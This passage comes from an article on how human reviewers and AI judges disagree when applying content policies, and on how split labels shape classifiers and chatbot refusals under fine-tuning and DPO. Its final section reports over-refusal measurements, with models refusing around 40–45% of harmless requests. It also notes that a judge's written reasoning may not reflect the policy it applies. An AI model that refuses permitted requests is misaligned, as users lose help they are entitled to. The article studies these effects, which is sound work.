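A three-to-two split has an entropy of 0.97, and an even split, which is impossible with five judges, would have an entropy of 1. The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81. Together with the 94% figure, this implies that the judges split three to two in about 53% of conversations and four to one in about 41%.

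Most conversations have nothing to do with equality, and the rule doesn't make clear whether a lasagne recipe that never mentions equal rights complies. This problem comes partly from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic wrote them for choosing between two responses, so a typical rule was to pick the one that "most supports" some value. The researchers changed this to a rule that every response "must support" the value. Two recipes that could tie under the original rule must each pass or fail under the adapted one. The 20 rules out of 56 therefore show how judges handle vague absolute rules, and the same judges might have agreed more often when comparing responses.

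### Telling judges how to interpret a rule

Courts face the same problem with vague statutes, and lawyers have developed methods for interpreting them. He et al. turned 12 of these methods into instructions for AI judges. A judge using the "narrow" method applies the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores any wider purpose, while one using the "broad" method considers what the rule's designer wanted to achieve. Other methods have the judge assume that every word adds meaning, or that anything missing from a list was left out on purpose.

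The five judges applied each method to the five rules that had divided them most. The table gives average entropy over all 5,000 conversations.

| A response must... | No method | Narrow | Broad | Best of the 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recognise a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| minimise unsupported assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| show caution and conservative judgment | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.42 |
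| indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| show flexibility and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.43 |

Prescribing a method usually reduced disagreement, but no single method worked best for every rule, and the broad method slightly increased disagreement about human control. Even the best results left a lot of disagreement. An average of 0.55 is equivalent to a four-to-one split in about three-quarters of conversations.

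The choice of method also changes the verdicts. Judges told to read a rule either narrowly or broadly often reversed the verdicts they had reached without instructions. A developer who picks the method with the lowest entropy therefore also chooses what the rule means, and may not have intended that meaning.

### Rewriting the rule

The other remedy was to change the text. He and colleagues had one judge model apply each of the 12 methods of interpretation, which gave 12 verdicts on each conversation. A smaller model proposed new wordings. In the more successful version, the researchers trained this smaller model with a reward based 80% on agreement among the 12 verdicts and 20% on character-level similarity to the original text. They then tested the new wordings on the 5,000 conversations, which they had kept out of training.

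One original rule was that a response "must discourage and oppose" torture, slavery, cruelty and degrading treatment. The chosen revision was that it "must not promote or condone" them, and average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. A single dissent among 12 verdicts gives an entropy of 0.41, so at most about 7% of conversations can have had any split after the revision, compared with at most about 64% before it.

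The rewrite turned a duty to oppose cruelty into a ban on promoting it. The paper's list of original and revised rules shows this change, although its discussion describes the reverse. A neutral answer about how the Atlantic slave trade worked may fail the original rule because it doesn't oppose anything, but it passes the revised one, as does the lasagne recipe. Agreement probably rose because the new rule no longer requires anything of the many responses that never mention cruelty.

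The revised rule differs from the original, though it may well be better, since few people want a chatbot to denounce torture in an unrelated conversation. The penalty for changing the text did little to prevent the change in meaning, because a few characters can reverse what a sentence means. Most of the seven people the researchers asked thought the meaning had not shifted substantially. All seven approved of another revision, which kept the duty to condemn cruelty by telling the model to "explicitly condemn and firmly oppose" it. The researchers preferred the lowest-entropy revision that a majority accepted.

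Revising a rule to increase agreement can make it easier for judges to agree on but change what it requires. The less successful version of the method, which relied on prompting alone, turned a rule about minimising long-term risks to humanity into a requirement to include "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme".

### Applying Bluesky's policy

Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested AI judges on the content policy of the social network Bluesky, using 4,000 of its posts. The judges were vision-language models, which process images as well as text. Two of the researchers labelled every post under the policy, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.813, and a third settled their disagreements. None of the three was a professional moderator.

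The researchers gave the models instructions ranging from brief definitions of Bluesky's labels to a full policy of about 3,000 words and 177 rules. More detail roughly halved the share of posts the models flagged and brought their decisions closer to the human labels. On 1,000 random posts, the best model caught 67% of the posts that the researchers considered unsafe, and 55% of its flags were correct. Bluesky's own system caught 12%, but all its flags were correct. The researchers considered only about 27 of the random posts unsafe, so these percentages are imprecise.

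Even so, 95–96% of a model's verdicts stayed the same whatever the level of detail. The two findings are compatible because violations are rare. A model that goes from flagging 8% of posts to 4% has halved its flags but changed only 4% of its verdicts. What a platform removes can therefore change a lot even when nearly all verdicts stay the same.

Two of the models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, usually gave the same label. Gwet's AC1 was 0.78 on posts that Bluesky had already moderated and higher on the rest. When their labels differed, the models tended to cite different parts of the policy. On posts that Gemma labeled rude and Qwen labeled safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of rudeness and Qwen more often cited the exceptions. The reason a model gives may not be what produced its label, but this pattern suggests where the policy needs a clearer order of priority.

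Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision on each post where Gemma and Qwen had disagreed. They could also answer "both" or "neither". Their kappa was only 0.27. On posts that one model labelled "rude" and the other "safe", they agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. A kappa below 0.813 is unsurprising, since these were the hardest posts in the set and there were four possible answers. But 0.27 is low enough to suggest that many of these posts are contested and that asking one more person would not settle them.

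### Models that read the policy while judging

Many moderation classifiers are trained on thousands of labelled examples without being given the written policy, and they learn whatever distinguishes the violations from the rest. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that instead take both a policy and an item as input, reason about how the policy applies to the item, and return a verdict. A developer can change the policy and get new verdicts without collecting new labels or retraining the model.

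A model trained on one policy can apply a different one poorly, even with the new policy in its prompt. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard, a safety model trained on its own fixed list of harms. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it scored 0.24 on F1, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of flags that are correct. The general-purpose model it was built from scored 0.44.

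OpenAI trained its internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding it for matching human experts' judgments, so people's reading of the policy still sets the standard. If the experts disagree, someone has to decide which of them the model should match.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model judged text under several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference labels for all of them. The two gpt-oss-safeguard models scored 46.3% and 43.6%, Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and the larger general model gpt-5-thinking 43.2%. Accuracy on individual policies can be much higher than these scores, because one mistake makes the whole answer incorrect. With five policies, for instance, a model that got each one right 86% of the time, independently, would score about 47%.

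OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform a model that reasons from the policy. This may be because the labels record how experts settle cases the policy leaves open, while a model working from the text alone has to settle them itself. OpenAI also warns that the model's written reasoning can include language that doesn't reflect the policy, so a persuasive explanation doesn't prove that the model applied the right rule.

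OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives advice similar to that for human reviewers. It recommends stating which rule takes precedence when rules conflict, giving examples near the boundary, avoiding words such as "generally" and "usually", and sending ambiguous cases to a person. Early testing suggested that policies of 400 to 600 tokens (roughly 300 to 450 words) work best and that adding more policies to the prompt slightly lowers accuracy.

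The full Bluesky policy is far longer than OpenAI advises, yet it improved the models' results in Majumdar and colleagues' test. They used different models, and much of the added text described exceptions, which settle cases that general explanation leaves open. Meta's policy is harder to use because, by their count, it runs to more than 26,000 words. A developer following OpenAI's advice would have to split it up or condense it, and condensing it would mean deciding which exceptions to drop.

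### Using only one judge

The simplest way to end disagreement between judges is to use only one. A single, highly repeatable judge treats similar posts alike, and decisions no longer depend on who reviews a post. If the judge misreads a rule, the team can correct the policy once and relabel everything.

An AI judge's labels may be about as good as another person's when the rule is specific. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), an AI judge and six people decided whether chatbot responses showed particular violations. The judge agreed with the people on 86.7% of comparisons, with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the kappa between people. But the test covered only 90 responses, and each person checked a response against one named violation, which is much easier than applying a whole policy.

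However, a single AI judge can settle an ambiguity in the policy without anyone noticing. Suppose 1,000 posts say that refugees "leech off our taxes". Human reviewers would disagree about whether that compares people with animals, and the policy team could see from the disagreement that the rule needed another sentence. A single AI judge might label all 1,000 posts as violations. The labels would be perfectly consistent, and the judge's interpretation would in effect become the rule without the policy team having decided on it.

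Consistent labeling mistakes may do more harm in training than scattered ones, as they did in Reidsma and Carletta's simulation. If an AI judge misinterprets the word "leech", a model trained on its labels is likely to learn the same misinterpretation.

Rerunning the judge or rewording the policy won't reliably expose these gaps, because a judge's changes of verdict are a poor guide to which items are ambiguous. Weng and colleagues used a sample that human labels split evenly between clear and ambiguous items. About 31% of GPT-5.6-sol's changes of verdict were on clear items after rewrites that kept the policy's meaning. If the changes fell at random, the figure would be about 30%, since half the items were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite preserved the meaning. The items that changed verdict also differed from judge to judge, with an overlap below 20% for every pair.

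Comparing several judges is more informative, provided they don't all have the same biases. The five models that He and colleagues tested all tended to read rules broadly, so they could agree on a reading that the policy's writers never intended. Human reviewers can also agree on an unintended reading, as they did when they passed the Knin cartoon about 40 times.

A team that uses one AI judge for everyday labels can still check the policy for hidden ambiguities. It could give a random sample of items to two or three models from different developers, and to trained people who can't see the models' verdicts. When these reviewers disagree and cite different clauses, the policy's owner can choose one reading and add it to the text. Human review is expensive, but it is the best protection against a mistake that all the models share.

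## How to turn split reviews into training labels

Training a model usually requires one label per item, but reviewers often supply two or three that conflict. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets. Splits were settled by majority vote in 48 of them, by bringing in additional people in 27 and by holding meetings in eight, while the disputed items were discarded in nine. A developer can also keep the disagreement in the data or send the item back to whoever wrote the policy.

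| What to do with a split item | What this assumes | What it costs | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take a majority vote | Somebody made a slip | More reviews | How close the vote was |
| Ask a policy expert | The policy has an answer and the expert knows it | Expert time | That competent people read the policy differently |
| Drop the item | The model can learn the rule without it | The hardest examples | That such items exist |
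| Keep the proportion of votes | The size of the split is worth learning | Several reviews per item, and a threshold for acting | Who dissented, and why |
| Keep each reviewer's label | Reviewers differ in consistent ways | Many labels per reviewer, and a choice of whom to follow | Why each reviewer chose that label |
| Return it to the policy team | The policy is unclear | Delay and relabelling | The original split, if the new label overwrites it |

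### What a majority vote can fix

Suppose three reviewers judge a post independently and each is right 85% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.85^3 + 3 \times 0.85^2 \times 0.15 \approx 94\%$$

Unanimous verdicts are right 99.5% of the time, but two-to-one verdicts are right only 85% of the time, no better than a single reviewer's. A dataset that keeps only the majority label records both the same way.

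If 60% of competent reviewers would remove a post, a panel of three deciding by majority vote will remove it about 65% of the time (0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4). Two such panels will agree with each other about 54% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²). Two single reviewers would agree 52% of the time, so tripling the number of reviews raises agreement by only two percentage points. Even two panels of nine would agree only 61% of the time.

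If most reviewers read the policy as requiring removal, a large enough panel will nearly always vote "remove", even if the people who wrote the policy meant something else. Majority voting therefore corrects careless mistakes, but it doesn't settle the right label when reviewers interpret the policy differently.

### Telling slips from contested posts

In the earlier example, two reviewers judged the same 1,000 posts. They agreed on removing 60 and keeping 860, and split on the other 80. Two very different explanations fit these counts equally well.

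Two different situations could produce the same reviews of these 1,000 posts. In the first, 64 posts break the rule and each reviewer makes a random mistake on about 4% of all posts. In the second, nobody would remove 833 of the posts, and 60% of reviewers would remove each of the remaining 167. There would then be no clear violations, and the reviewers split on 80 of the contested posts and happened to agree on the other 87.

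Sending the 80 split posts to a third reviewer separates the two explanations.

| Why the reviewers split | Posts a third reviewer would remove | Labels that would change if someone else broke the ties |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips | 8 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Contested posts | 48 of 80 | 38 of 80 |

A team can therefore have two more people break the ties separately and compare their answers. If they agree on nearly all 80 posts, a majority vote is a good method. If they agree on only about half, the vote mostly reflects who happened to be on the panel. Real queues will contain some posts on which tie-breakers would reliably agree and some on which they wouldn't.

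### Three datasets from the same reviews

Suppose two reviewers agree on 920 posts and split on 80, and a third reviewer breaks the ties by removing 48 of the 80. A classifier matches the first two reviewers on 874 of the posts they agreed on and matches the third on 50 of the split posts. The classifier's measured accuracy depends on how the team handled the split posts.

| | Third reviewer breaks ties | Drop split posts | Keep the first two votes as a proportion |
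|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in the dataset | 1,000 | 920 | 1,000 |
| Labelled "violates" | 108 | 60 | 60 |
| Labelled "does not violate" | 892 | 860 | 860 |
| Labelled half and half | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Classifier's apparent accuracy | 92.4% | 95.0% | 91.4% |
| Highest possible accuracy | 100% | 100% | 96% |

In the last column, accuracy is the chance that the classifier's label matches that of a reviewer picked at random from the first two. On a split post, the label matches only one of the two, so even a flawless classifier can't exceed 96%.

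Dropping the split posts raises the score without improving the classifier. It also removes a large share of the useful data, because the 80 split posts are only 8% of all posts but 57% of the 140 that at least one reviewer wanted to remove. And if the posts are contested, the 87 on which the first two reviewers happened to agree stay in the dataset and look like clear cases.

Dropping split items can also change the mix of labels. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test of how language models assign responsibility and blame. Its creators removed 1,161 of 8,800 questions because two experts had answered them differently. The test's broad composition stayed similar, but the label frequencies changed.

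Dropping items may help when many labels are plainly wrong. In *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026), software flagged suspected labelling errors. Removing the flagged items from one training set, 3.75% of the total, slightly lowered the resulting model's score, from 0.935 to 0.932. Removing 35% of a much noisier set raised the score of the model trained on it from 0.644 to 0.658. The items the software flagged may not be the ones that competent reviewers would dispute.

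### Asking an expert or going back to the policy

When Majumdar and colleagues labelled posts under Bluesky's policy, their two annotators disagreed on 31 of the randomly chosen posts. They settled 21 of these by discussion, which also led to clearer guidelines, and a third annotator decided the other ten. With those guidelines, the two disagreed another 283 times on harder sets of posts, and the third annotator decided all of those.

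An expert's ruling is quick, and if one expert makes all of them, similar posts should get similar labels. But if the policy doesn't cover a post, the expert is making up a rule, and the other reviewers and the policy team may not hear about it. To prevent this, the expert can cite the clause that decides each case. If no clause does, the post should go to the policy team.

Posts should also go back when annotators could label them only by guessing at someone's intent or history. Under the guidelines for *RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a moderation test that uses images and text, annotators flag these cases for a separate decision instead of forcing them into a label.

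Sending a post back to the policy team is slow. If the team decides that "leech" counts as an animal comparison even as a verb, somebody must also find and relabel the older posts that used it that way. Until the team decides, the developer can leave disputed posts out of training, as long as this is temporary and somebody keeps a list of them.

### How majority labels flatter a classifier

In the best-known work on this problem, *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues asked how classifiers would score if their output were compared with each person's labels instead of the majority's. Some labels are slips, so the researchers first estimated each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item repeatedly.

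They estimated the rate of slips from items that people had labelled twice. If a person departs from their primary label with probability $p$, they will contradict themselves on a share $r = 2p(1-p)$ of repeated items, so

$$p = \frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - 2r}}{2}$$

On comments that 55–60% of people labeled "toxic", people contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which gives a $p$ of about 18%. Correcting for this turns a 60–40 vote into roughly 65–35, which reduces the disagreement but doesn't eliminate it.

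The researchers applied the method to 1.8 million online comments that Google's Jigsaw unit had collected, each with four to ten labels. They measured performance by ROC AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random toxic comment above a random acceptable one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A popular classifier scored 0.973 against the majority labels but only 0.726 against people's primary labels. A classifier that always predicted the majority label would have scored 0.734 against the primary labels, so the popular one could improve very little by matching the majority better.

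The imaginary classifier's recall was 0.494, meaning that about half of people's stable "toxic" verdicts were on comments that the majority called acceptable.

A classifier that ranked comments by how many people objected to them would have a higher ROC AUC than the 0.734 that Gordon and colleagues took as the upper limit, because their imaginary classifier answers only yes or no. The ranking classifier would still have to remove or keep each comment, though, and people would still disagree with many of its decisions. We also can't assume the drop would be the same size for trained reviewers, because Jigsaw asked crowd workers whether comments were toxic. When Gordon and colleagues looked at labels for the meanings of words, an imaginary classifier that always gave the majority's answer matched people's primary labels 99.7% of the time.

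### What the proportion of votes adds

A proportional label, often called a soft label, records the share of reviewers who said "violates", such as 0.67 for two out of three. Training then penalizes the model for predicting a probability too close to 0 or 1. In *Handling Disagreement in Hate Speech Modelling*, Kralj Novak, Scantamburlo and colleagues (2022) included each item once for every label it received, even when the labels conflicted, which had much the same effect. The resulting models agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another, with an alpha of about 0.6 for both.

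Two studies from 2026 tested whether this helps on contested items. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo trained small language models on HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal. Nearly half of the training posts had split votes.

| Training labels | Accuracy on all test posts | On unanimous posts | On split posts |
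|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 69.1% | 80.1% | 57.9% |
| Proportion of votes | 69.1% | 80.2% | 57.7% |
| Each worker's own labels | 68.8% | 82.6% | 54.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that no training method closes the gap and that the labelling task should be redesigned instead, for example with a graded scale of harm. The table is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because they scored every model against the majority label. If many of the split posts are contested, another three workers would often have produced a different majority, and no model could reliably predict the recorded label. The third method also averaged its predictions for the individual workers, which combined them into something like a vote again.

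On posts that had divided workers between "hateful" and "offensive", the model trained with that method had an average confidence of 0.50 in its wrong answers, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on majority labels. A platform could send low-confidence posts to human reviewers, but this works only if the model is more confident when it is right, and the comparison doesn't show whether it is.

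*What Majority Labels Hide* (Bazaid and Zubiaga, 2026) covers a case closer to that of trained reviewers. Native speakers of Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic applied written guidelines on sexism to 6,731 YouTube comments, with three people judging each one. The guidelines described eight types of sexism and gave pairs of similar comments with opposite labels. The annotators labelled at least 95% of the hidden, clear-cut test items correctly and repeated their own earlier labels 93% of the time. They still split on 34% of comments, so careless mistakes can explain only a minority of the disagreement.

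Models trained on majority labels, and GPT-5.6 Terra using the annotators' definition, were wrong on 30–45% of the split comments and 9–23% of the unanimous ones. Their overall scores were close, but GPT-5.6 Terra flagged too much, while the trained models more often missed comments that every annotator had called sexist. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged "Sister, the hijab is an obligation for us as Muslim women, not a choice", which all three Egyptian annotators had not flagged. A platform that compared only the overall scores wouldn't know whether the model it chose would remove too many comments or too few.

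Training on vote proportions usually moved the models' predictions closer to the annotators' votes on split comments but further from them on unanimous ones. The training had mainly made the predictions less confident on all comments. That may suit a platform that wants to find doubtful posts, but if most of the queue is clear-cut, the loss on unanimous comments outweighs the gain on split ones.

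Proportions also leave out who dissented. Suppose 30 posts each have a two-to-one vote. One strict reviewer may have dissented on all 30, or three reviewers may have dissented on ten each. The labels are the same in both cases, but the strict reviewer may need retraining, while the scattered dissent is more likely to come from slips or difficult posts. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, found a similar problem when emotions were labeled in a Hemingway novel. One of their three annotators had named an emotion for only 184 of 1,677 passages. Counting the blanks as "no emotion" would have added many disagreements that the annotators had not expressed.

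### Choosing whose judgement to follow

Keeping each reviewer's labels makes it possible to decide whose judgement counts. In *Jury Learning* (2022), Gordon, Patel and colleagues trained a model to predict how each person in a dataset would rate a new comment. The model's user then specifies the makeup of a jury of 12, such as six women and six men. The software repeatedly draws people who match that makeup, predicts their ratings and combines the predictions into a verdict.

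On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, a standard classifier's predictions differed from individual annotators' ratings by 0.90 on average, and by 1.12 for Black annotators. The jury model reduced these errors to 0.61 and 0.65. A version given annotators' demographic groups but not their identities had an average error of 0.81, so most of the improvement came from learning about individuals. If someone reserves two seats for Black jurors, the opinions they get will depend on which two the software draws.

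The researchers also asked volunteer moderators, mostly from the chat service Discord, to design juries for an imaginary platform. The share of non-white members in the 16 usable juries was 2.9 times that in the pool of people who had labelled the data, and the juries' verdicts differed from a standard classifier's on 14% of comments. Gordon and colleagues attribute the difference to the juries' diversity, but some of it may come from the jury model, since it predicted ratings better than the standard classifier even when the mix of people stayed the same.

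A written policy is supposed to lead to the same answer whoever applies it. If changing the jury changes the verdict, either the jurors are following their own views or the policy can be read in more than one way. Choosing a jury then amounts to choosing a reading, and adding a sentence to the policy would make that choice more openly.

### One answer and the people it overrules

When 60% of reviewers vote to remove a post, the platform still has to decide whether to remove it. Two users who write the same sentence should get the same result, and users can't follow a rule whose meaning depends on who reviews their posts. Wang and colleagues consider a single label appropriate when a dataset is meant to enforce one interpretation, but not when it is meant to record a range of opinion.

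A majority vote may overrule the one reviewer who understood the post. One of the Tigray annotators, who had been archiving harmful posts, recognised "Clean the cockroaches" as genocidal when a colleague did not. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos point out that coded language may be apparent only to members of the group it targets. If only one of the three reviewers on each panel belongs to that group, that reviewer will be outvoted whenever the other two miss the meaning. Weighting votes by reliability can make this worse when reliability is estimated from how often a reviewer agrees with colleagues.

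Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different splits. If the dissenter knows something the others don't, the others should hear it before anyone counts votes, and the label may well change. If everyone understands the post but reads the policy differently, the policy's owner has to pick a reading. The team can then train the model on that reading, but it should keep the dissenting labels, which it will need if the policy changes or if the same group of reviewers keeps being overruled.

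### What the dataset should record

If the developer publishes only final labels, most of the information about which items split reviewers is lost, and later users can't count on software to recover it. Bazaid and Zubiaga tested whether their models could rank split comments above unanimous ones. The best ROC AUC was 0.67, compared with about 0.60 for a simple method based on word counts.

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 published papers. The papers usually described how researchers recruited annotators and how much the annotators labelled, but often omitted how the annotators were trained, how much they agreed and how their disagreements were resolved.

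*Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), a study of comments about Bangladesh's July uprising, gives a good example of how to record disagreements. For each disputed comment, its log keeps both original labels, the annotators' confidence, the senior validator's decision and the final label. A log for content policy reviews needs a few more fields. The entry below is an invented example.

| Field | Example |
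|---|---|
| What reviewers saw | "Refugees leech off our taxes", without the thread |
| Policy version | The text in force on the day of review |
| Original labels | Reviewer 17: violates; Reviewer 42: does not violate |
| Clause each reviewer cited | 17: animal comparisons; 42: permitted insults |
| Blank or escalated reviews | None |
| How the team settled it | Ruling by a policy expert, who cited no clause |
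| Final label | Violates |
| Status | Contested; with the policy team |

Each reviewer should keep the same ID number throughout the dataset, so that a user can see whether one person accounts for most of the dissent. The numbers needn't reveal anyone's name. Blank responses need a different code from "does not violate".

The documentation should also give totals for the whole dataset: how many items split, how many the team settled by each method, and how common each label was before and after it resolved the splits. If the team dropped items, it should publish them separately where it can. A user could then test a classifier on the split items alone. In the worked example, this test would have shown that the classifier matched the tie-breaker on only 50 of the 80 split items.

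## How contested labels change what a model refuses

Suppose a developer has 1,000 requests much like the one for a newspaper letter complaining that refugees live off public money. The policy doesn't settle whether a chatbot should help with them. Reviewers marked 600 for refusal and the other 400 for a helpful answer. How the trained model handles the next such request depends on the training method as well as the labels.

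### Learning the share of "refuse" labels

The simplest method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model on requests paired with approved responses to make those responses more likely. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as minimising cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the model gives the approved response a lower probability. The paper also cites research showing that the first word a model produces largely determines whether it refuses. It is therefore reasonable to treat refusing and helping as two labels in an ordinary classification problem.

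If the model can't tell the 1,000 requests apart, it must refuse each with the same probability, $q$. When a share $s$ of the labels favours refusal, the average penalty is

$$L(q) = -s \ln q - (1-s)\ln(1-q)$$

If $s$ is the share of "refuse" labels and $q$ is the model's probability of refusing, the slope of the average cross-entropy loss with respect to $q$ is $-s/q + (1-s)/(1-q)$, which is zero when $q = s$. When 60% of the labels are "refuse", the model therefore learns to refuse with a probability of 60%.

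Suppose a chatbot gives refusal a 60% probability for a certain request. If it picks its words at random according to their probabilities, six in ten users who make that request get a refusal. If it always picks the most likely word, all of them do. In that case, a drop in the share of "refuse" labels from 51% to 49% would switch the chatbot from refusing everyone to helping everyone, so two slightly different panels of reviewers could produce opposite behaviour.

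This argument assumes that training reaches the minimum, that the model can produce any probability, and that no other training data affects these requests. Its least realistic assumption is that the model cannot distinguish between the requests. If reviewers happened to choose refusal more often for letters that mention taxes, the model could learn to refuse those letters, even though no rule concerns taxes. A large model may also memorise individual labels.

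### Learning from pairs of responses

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train a model on people's preferences without reinforcement learning. For each request, a reviewer compares two responses and picks the better one. Let A be a refusal and B a helpful answer. The method, known as DPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, called the reference model. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) writes the comparison as a margin:

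$$d = \beta\left[\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(B)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(A)$ is the probability that the current model gives response A, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)$ is the same probability for the reference model. The margin starts at zero and becomes positive if training makes refusal more likely relative to helping. Smaller values of $\beta$ let the model move further from its starting point.

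DPO treats $\sigma(d) = 1/(1+e^{-d})$ as the probability that a reviewer prefers A. If a share $s$ of reviewers do prefer A, the average loss is

$$L(d) = -s\ln\sigma(d) - (1-s)\ln\sigma(-d)$$

and its slope is $\sigma(d) - s$. At the start, $\sigma(d)$ is one half. If exactly half of the labels favour refusal, the slope is zero, the opposing labels cancel, and the model keeps its earlier balance between refusing and helping.

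Any imbalance in the labels breaks this cancellation. At the minimum, $\sigma(d) = s$, which rearranges to

$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A)}{\pi_\theta(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{s}{1-s}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When $\beta$ is 0.1, the exponent is 10, so a small majority has a large effect. The table applies both formulas to a model that refused 10% of these requests before training and can give only responses A and B.

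| Labels favouring refusal | Refusals after supervised fine-tuning | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 40% | 0.2% |
| 45% | 45% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 55% | 55% | 45% |
| 60% | 60% | 86% |

These figures depend on the same assumptions as before, and a short training run stops far from the minimum. But their direction matches what *No Preference Left Behind* (2024) reported from actual DPO training on conflicting preferences. Margins grew for the majority's preferences, while margins for the minority's preferences stayed negative and kept falling.

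A third possible response can change the result again. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies reward models, which learn to predict people's preferences and are then used to train chatbots. It proves that when those people differ, a standard reward model ranks responses by Borda count, the average chance that a response beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and that every pair of responses is equally likely to be compared.

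Suppose 60% of reviewers rank a refusal first, a full answer second and a vague half-answer last. The other 40% rank the full answer first, the half-answer second and the refusal last. The refusal beats each alternative 60% of the time. The full answer beats the refusal 40% of the time and the half-answer every time, an average of 70%. The reward model therefore learns to score the full answer highest, although most reviewers preferred the refusal. If reviewers had compared only the refusal and the full answer, the refusal would have scored higher.

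### What happens with real disagreement

If the cancellation argument described real training well, a reward model trained on every reviewer's vote would give similar scores to two responses that divided reviewers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, tested this with two datasets of response pairs. In one, MultiPref, four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs and disagreed on 39%.

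The reward models scored one response above the other by about as much when people had disagreed as when they had agreed. On MultiPref, the researchers used the size of this gap to predict which pairs people had disagreed on. The ROC AUC was 0.46 for a model trained on majority labels and 0.44 for one trained on every vote, both slightly worse than chance. A model that predicted a range of rewards for each response reached 0.62.

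The likely reason is that the answers in a real pair differ in ways a model can detect. Length differences contributed to 38% of the MultiPref disagreements the researchers analysed. If most people in the dataset prefer longer answers, a model can pick the longer one with high confidence even on a pair where people disagreed over length.

Only about 5% of those disagreements were over whether to comply or refuse. One was about a request for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government. The annotators were also giving their own preferences, not applying a content policy, so the study is better evidence about how reward models treat split votes than about refusals.

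Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, compared ways of handling disagreement among raters. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot responses on gender-related subjects, and trained seven models with DPO on five versions of the toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating lowered the models' toxicity score by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking a majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous items by 0.039.

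The unanimous set was probably much smaller than the others, at roughly 260 items, because people gave different ratings on about 85% of the 1,761 items. But the amount of data doesn't fully explain the results. Averaging produced one rating per item, as majority voting did, and worked almost as well as keeping all 5,475 ratings. The study didn't measure refusals. A model can become less toxic by refusing more often or by answering more politely, and the toxicity score doesn't distinguish between the two.

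### Changing only the labels

In *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations*, Lyu and Rahmani (2026) measured refusals, using AI labels instead of human ones. They kept the requests and responses fixed and compared two methods for deciding which response in each pair was better. Both methods used the same eight rules and the same labelling model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

In the rule-based method, Llama answered narrow questions, such as what the request was about, whether it asked for a specific method, and whether the response was a refusal. A program then applied the rules to Llama's answers. For example, if a request asked how to do something on a sensitive topic, the rules counted a refusal as justified and a substantive answer as harmful. In the other method, Llama read one-sentence versions of the rules and gave a verdict directly. Both methods ranked helpful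 answers highest, followed by justified refusals, partial answers, unjustified refusals and harmful answers.

The two methods gave opposite labels to 93 of 443 pairs, or 21%. Lyu and Rahmani trained Gemma-4-12B-it, a 12-billion-parameter model, on each set of labels using DPO, with five runs per set. They then tested it on 1,319 harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones and on 655 toxic requests. They also trained it on a third set of labels, for which Llama had interpreted the request separately for each response, so it could read the same request differently for the two responses in a pair.

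| Training labels | Pairs labelled differently from the rule-based set | Harmless requests refused | Toxic requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | – | 45.19% | 86.11% |
| Rules, one reading per request | 0 | 40.47% | 85.01% |
| Rules, a new reading with each response | 61 | 44.61% | 85.07% |
| AI judge | 93 | 45.58% | 84.76% |

The model's refusal rate on harmless requests was 5.11 percentage points lower after training on the rule-based labels than after training on the judge's labels (95% confidence interval 4.69 to 5.53). The difference on toxic requests was 0.24 points and could easily be chance, though this doesn't prove that the two sets of labels are equally safe.

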